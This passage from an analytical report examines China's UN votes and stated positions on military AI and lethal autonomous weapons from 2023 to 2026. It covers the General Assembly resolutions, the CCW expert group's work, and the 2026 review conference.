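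In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI. China had already accepted something close to this in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", the wording Sun had used in the First Committee a month before.

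The Lima statement covers only the last decision in a long process, while Mexico's text covers the whole system. If software screens radar data, concludes that missiles are on their way and recommends a response, a president might then have six minutes to approve or reject it. This would satisfy the Lima statement because a person makes the decision. Whether it would meet the Assembly's demand depends on how closely people supervised the earlier steps. Many of the experts Klare describes worry about those steps because false or corrupted data could push leaders into a mistaken launch.

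China abstained even though the resolution is not binding, perhaps because it accepts human control over the final order but doesn't want the Assembly to set terms for its warning and communication systems. It may also prefer to discuss nuclear matters with other nuclear powers.

### Which commitments an outsider could check

China's promises about diplomacy are the easiest to check, because the UN publishes China's votes, the drafts it sponsors and much of what its delegates say. On military AI, China's votes match its call for a UN process. Its complaints about export controls can also be checked, because governments, including China's, publish most of their trade rules.

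Promises about conduct in war are harder to check, but not impossible. Investigators can examine afterwards whether a strike hit civilians and whether the attackers took precautions. To find out what part AI played, they would usually need access to the army's software and logs. Human responsibility would be easier to check if China published rules specifying which officer is accountable for an AI system's mistake. A court or a journalist could then compare the rules with what happened after an accident.

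Outside observers can't confirm that a weapon is under human control. Someone watching a demonstration may see an operator with a stop button but can't tell whether the same drones can fly with the button disabled. The promise about nuclear decisions is even harder to verify, because every nuclear state, including the United States, keeps its command systems secret. No inspection could settle whether a country is seeking "absolute military superiority", because that is a claim about its intentions.

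China does not object to verification in principle. In both 2024 and 2025, Sun called for a legally binding protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but he did not ask for anything similar on military AI in either speech. No army wants foreigners to read its code, but China could make its promise of human control much easier to test without admitting inspectors, by publishing a list of the weapons it considers "relevant" and the point at which a person must approve an attack.

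## 2023 to 2026: the votes on autonomous weapons

China says it wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, yet it abstained each time the General Assembly voted on them from 2023 to 2025. These abstentions are harder to explain than its votes on military AI, which match its speeches.

### The 2023 and 2024 resolutions

Seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee in 2022. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law. According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument".

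Austria and a group of states from several regions brought the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. It asked Secretary-General Guterres to report on states' views about the weapons and how to deal with them, a much smaller request than a treaty. The committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. China abstained both times, while Russia and India voted against.

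Between those two votes, on 17 November, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a new mandate. It could meet for up to 20 days over the next two years to work out "a set of elements of an instrument", which might or might not be binding. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the mandate did not oblige anyone to negotiate a protocol. Since the parties decide by consensus, China also accepted it.

China abstained again on the second resolution, 79/62, which went further by setting up informal consultations in New York in 2025. The committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) welcomed the consultations as the first such talks to include all states, and Human Rights Watch described them as "a new forum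 under UN auspices".

The choice of forum affects which states have a say in decisions. The CCW has 128 parties, so about a third of the UN's members can attend the GGE only as observers.

The consultations took place over two days in May 2025. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet in New York again and prepare a more ambitious resolution aimed at a new treaty. Russia saw no added value in the meetings, and the United States called them "not helpful".

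### What the Assembly asked for in 2025

Austria and twenty other states, including Cuba and Venezuela, submitted the third draft on 14 October 2025. The draft has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what the Assembly wants done:

1. States should take a comprehensive and inclusive approach to autonomous weapons and hold further exchanges about them.
2. States urgently need to address the weapons in the context of the CCW, and more of them should join the convention.
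3. The CCW's parties should work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".
4. The Assembly will take up the subject again at its 2026 session.

This text was cautious. The sponsors left the drafting to the GGE, where China wanted it, and did not ask for another round of New York consultations, set a deadline or call for negotiations to begin.

The committee had planned to vote on 4 November, but Austria found errors in two paragraphs and asked for a corrected version. One correction removed international criminal law from the list of laws that apply to autonomous weapons. The committee approved the text on 6 November by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. China abstained, as did Argentina, Burundi, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. On 1 December the Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/57 by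 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China's.

Before voting on the whole text, the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, three of them operative. China abstained on all eleven, as did Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The table compares China's votes in the committee with those of three other military powers.

| First Committee vote | China | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
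| 2023 resolution | Abstained | For | Against | Against |
| 2024 resolution | Abstained | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 resolution | Abstained | Against | Against | For |
| 2025: paragraph on future negotiations in the CCW | Abstained | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2025: all eleven separate votes | 11 abstentions | 7 for, 4 against | 5 against, 6 abstentions | 8 for, 3 abstentions |

The United States opposed the 2025 resolution but voted for seven of its paragraphs. China did not vote for any paragraph, though some were close to its own views. One expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and lower the threshold for conflict, much as China had warned in its 2016 position paper. Another took note of the 2024 resolution on military AI, which China had voted for, although that paragraph also mentioned a Human Rights Council resolution that China may not have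 wanted to endorse.

China abstained in all eleven votes, which suggests that it objected to the resolution as a whole more than to particular sentences, although a state can have good reasons to abstain on a paragraph it mostly agrees with, such as a single phrase it dislikes.

### Does the forum explain the abstention?

China explained its vote right after the committee approved the text. The machine-generated transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025) contains errors, but China's two main reasons are clear.

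China's first reason was that the CCW is the appropriate forum. Its delegate mentioned the eleven guiding principles on LAWS that states had agreed there, welcomed the GGE's progress since the previous year, and said the priority was to avoid disrupting its work. Its second reason was that the text ignored lethality and so broadened the subject. China wanted states to agree on the defining characteristics of LAWS and then negotiate a binding instrument on that basis.

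The argument about the forum fits the 2024 resolution well, because a state that wanted all the work done in Geneva had a reason not to support creating a second place to discuss autonomous weapons. It fits the 2025 resolution badly, because the Assembly asked the CCW's own parties to finish the GGE's work.

Other states that preferred the CCW still voted for the resolution. India told the committee that the CCW was the appropriate forum and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. It abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations but supported the resolution as a whole. UN Transcripts records that on 4 November the United Kingdom spoke for fifteen states, including Japan and South Korea, that wanted any negotiations to take place within the CCW. Two days later, thirteen of the fifteen voted for the resolution, while Poland and Türkiye abstained.

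In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", China's preferred forum, on the basis of the group's draft, known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the statement. Two months later China abstained on a resolution that asked for less than a move towards negotiations.

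China could reply that the 2025 text still kept a second discussion going. The text encouraged further exchanges without specifying where, welcomed the New York consultations, and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Russia complained openly that an agenda item in New York would put pressure on the GGE. A group that works by consensus may find it harder to compromise if some members expect to get more from a majority vote elsewhere.

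There is little sign, however, that the New York consultations disrupted the GGE. The progress that China welcomed took place in the same year, and China did not explain how the talks might have caused disruption.

China's preference for the CCW, where it has a veto, also conflicts with what it says about military AI in general. On that broader subject, it wants the UN to be the main platform, with every country involved, and it objects to rules made by a few. The CCW has many members, but it leaves out dozens of the developing countries for which China often claims to speak.

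### The objection about lethality

China's second reason has a clearer basis in the text. The resolution's title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but most of its paragraphs omit "lethal". Without that word, the resolution could cover weapons that disable people without killing them, or that attack only equipment. China has asked the GGE to treat anti-equipment weapons separately, and lethality is the first of China's five criteria. Iran made the same objection. China's delegate said the text "continues to overlook" lethality, which implies that China objected to earlier versions for the same reason.

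Covering all autonomous weapons, not only lethal ones, can make agreement harder, because a treaty that broad might also restrict systems that shoot down drones or missiles. But the resolution is not binding and contains no definitions, so states that supported it could still argue in Geneva for a treaty on lethal weapons only. Leaving out the word "lethal" may also be sensible, because an autonomous weapon aimed at a truck can kill the driver.

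The third operative paragraph is the best test of the two objections, which concern the forum and the missing word "lethal". China abstained on it even though it deals only with work inside the CCW and gives the GGE's full name, including "lethal". The paragraph also requires no further meetings in New York and sets no date. The two objections therefore cannot fully explain China's vote.

The remaining phrase is "with a view to future negotiations". The United States and Israel objected that such language went beyond what states had agreed in the GGE, whose mandate leaves the nature of any instrument open. China did not make that objection, which would have been odd from a state that says it wants a binding instrument. The order of steps is a more likely explanation. Under the paragraph, states would move to negotiations from the GGE's elements, which describe LAWS broadly. China wants states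 to agree on the defining characteristics first, presumably ones closer to its own list.

### "When the conditions are mature"

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the same point more vaguely in its October 2025 speech to the First Committee, supporting negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In its explanation of vote a month later, China named one condition, consensus on the characteristics of LAWS, but did not say how detailed that consensus must be or whether there are other conditions.

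There is a reasonable case for waiting to negotiate. If states start before they agree on the subject, they may spend years of the negotiations arguing about definitions. A treaty without the main military powers would also leave out many of the weapons that matter most. In the November debate, Russia said that existing law applies fully to LAWS and needs no modernisation, and it rejected "artificial bans" on developing or using them. No treaty negotiated by consensus can succeed while Russia holds that view.

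But nobody has defined maturity, and any party to the CCW can say that it has not been reached. As long as Russia and the United States oppose binding rules, China can call for them in Geneva without much risk of having to accept any. China could show that it was serious by saying what would count as sufficient agreement, or by voting for a paragraph that mentions future negotiations in its preferred forum without setting a date.

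Abstaining also had the diplomatic advantage of keeping China from voting with the United States, Russia and Israel against most of the developing world. Voting in favour would have made it harder for China to argue later that the time for negotiations had not come. China gave neither as a reason, but both are consistent with its abstaining for three years while the resolutions changed.

### The agreement of September 2026 and the fourth resolution

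In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a text defining LAWS, which brought one of China's conditions closer to being met. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then the number of states willing to use the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations had risen from 42 to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research.

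China could have blocked the agreement under the consensus rule but did not. This does not mean that states have accepted China's idea of what to ban. In 2022, China had already made room for a broad definition by dividing the weapons into two classes. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Red Cross responded by warning about the "unconstrained development and use" of autonomous weapons. China's proposed ban would not cover the development of these weapons.

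The subject returned to the First Committee the following month. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the number of states in favour at 163, close to the totals of earlier years. That total alone does not show whether China abstained for a fourth time. The full Assembly also has to adopt the text after the committee vote.

### The review conference of November 2026

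The larger decision was due in Geneva in November 2026, at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Delegates from more than 120 states attended. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He had originally called for such an instrument to be concluded by the end of that year.

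On 21 November the conference agreed to give experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but states did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weaker result to Russia's opposition and says rights groups had wanted more.

China's part in the outcome is less clear. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", a description that could also include China. That phrase alone is not a fair basis for counting China among the opponents of binding rules, which it has officially supported. China did not stop the conference from leaving the question open, but it probably could not have persuaded Russia and the United States to settle it.

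The result gives China much of what it asked for in the First Committee. The work stays in the CCW, every party keeps its veto, and the experts can keep discussing which characteristics matter. States have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding. On this question, China's stated position is closer to Guterres's than to Russia's or the United States'. To act on that position, China would have to argue for a binding protocol before the two years end in 2028, even if states have not accepted all five of its criteria by then.
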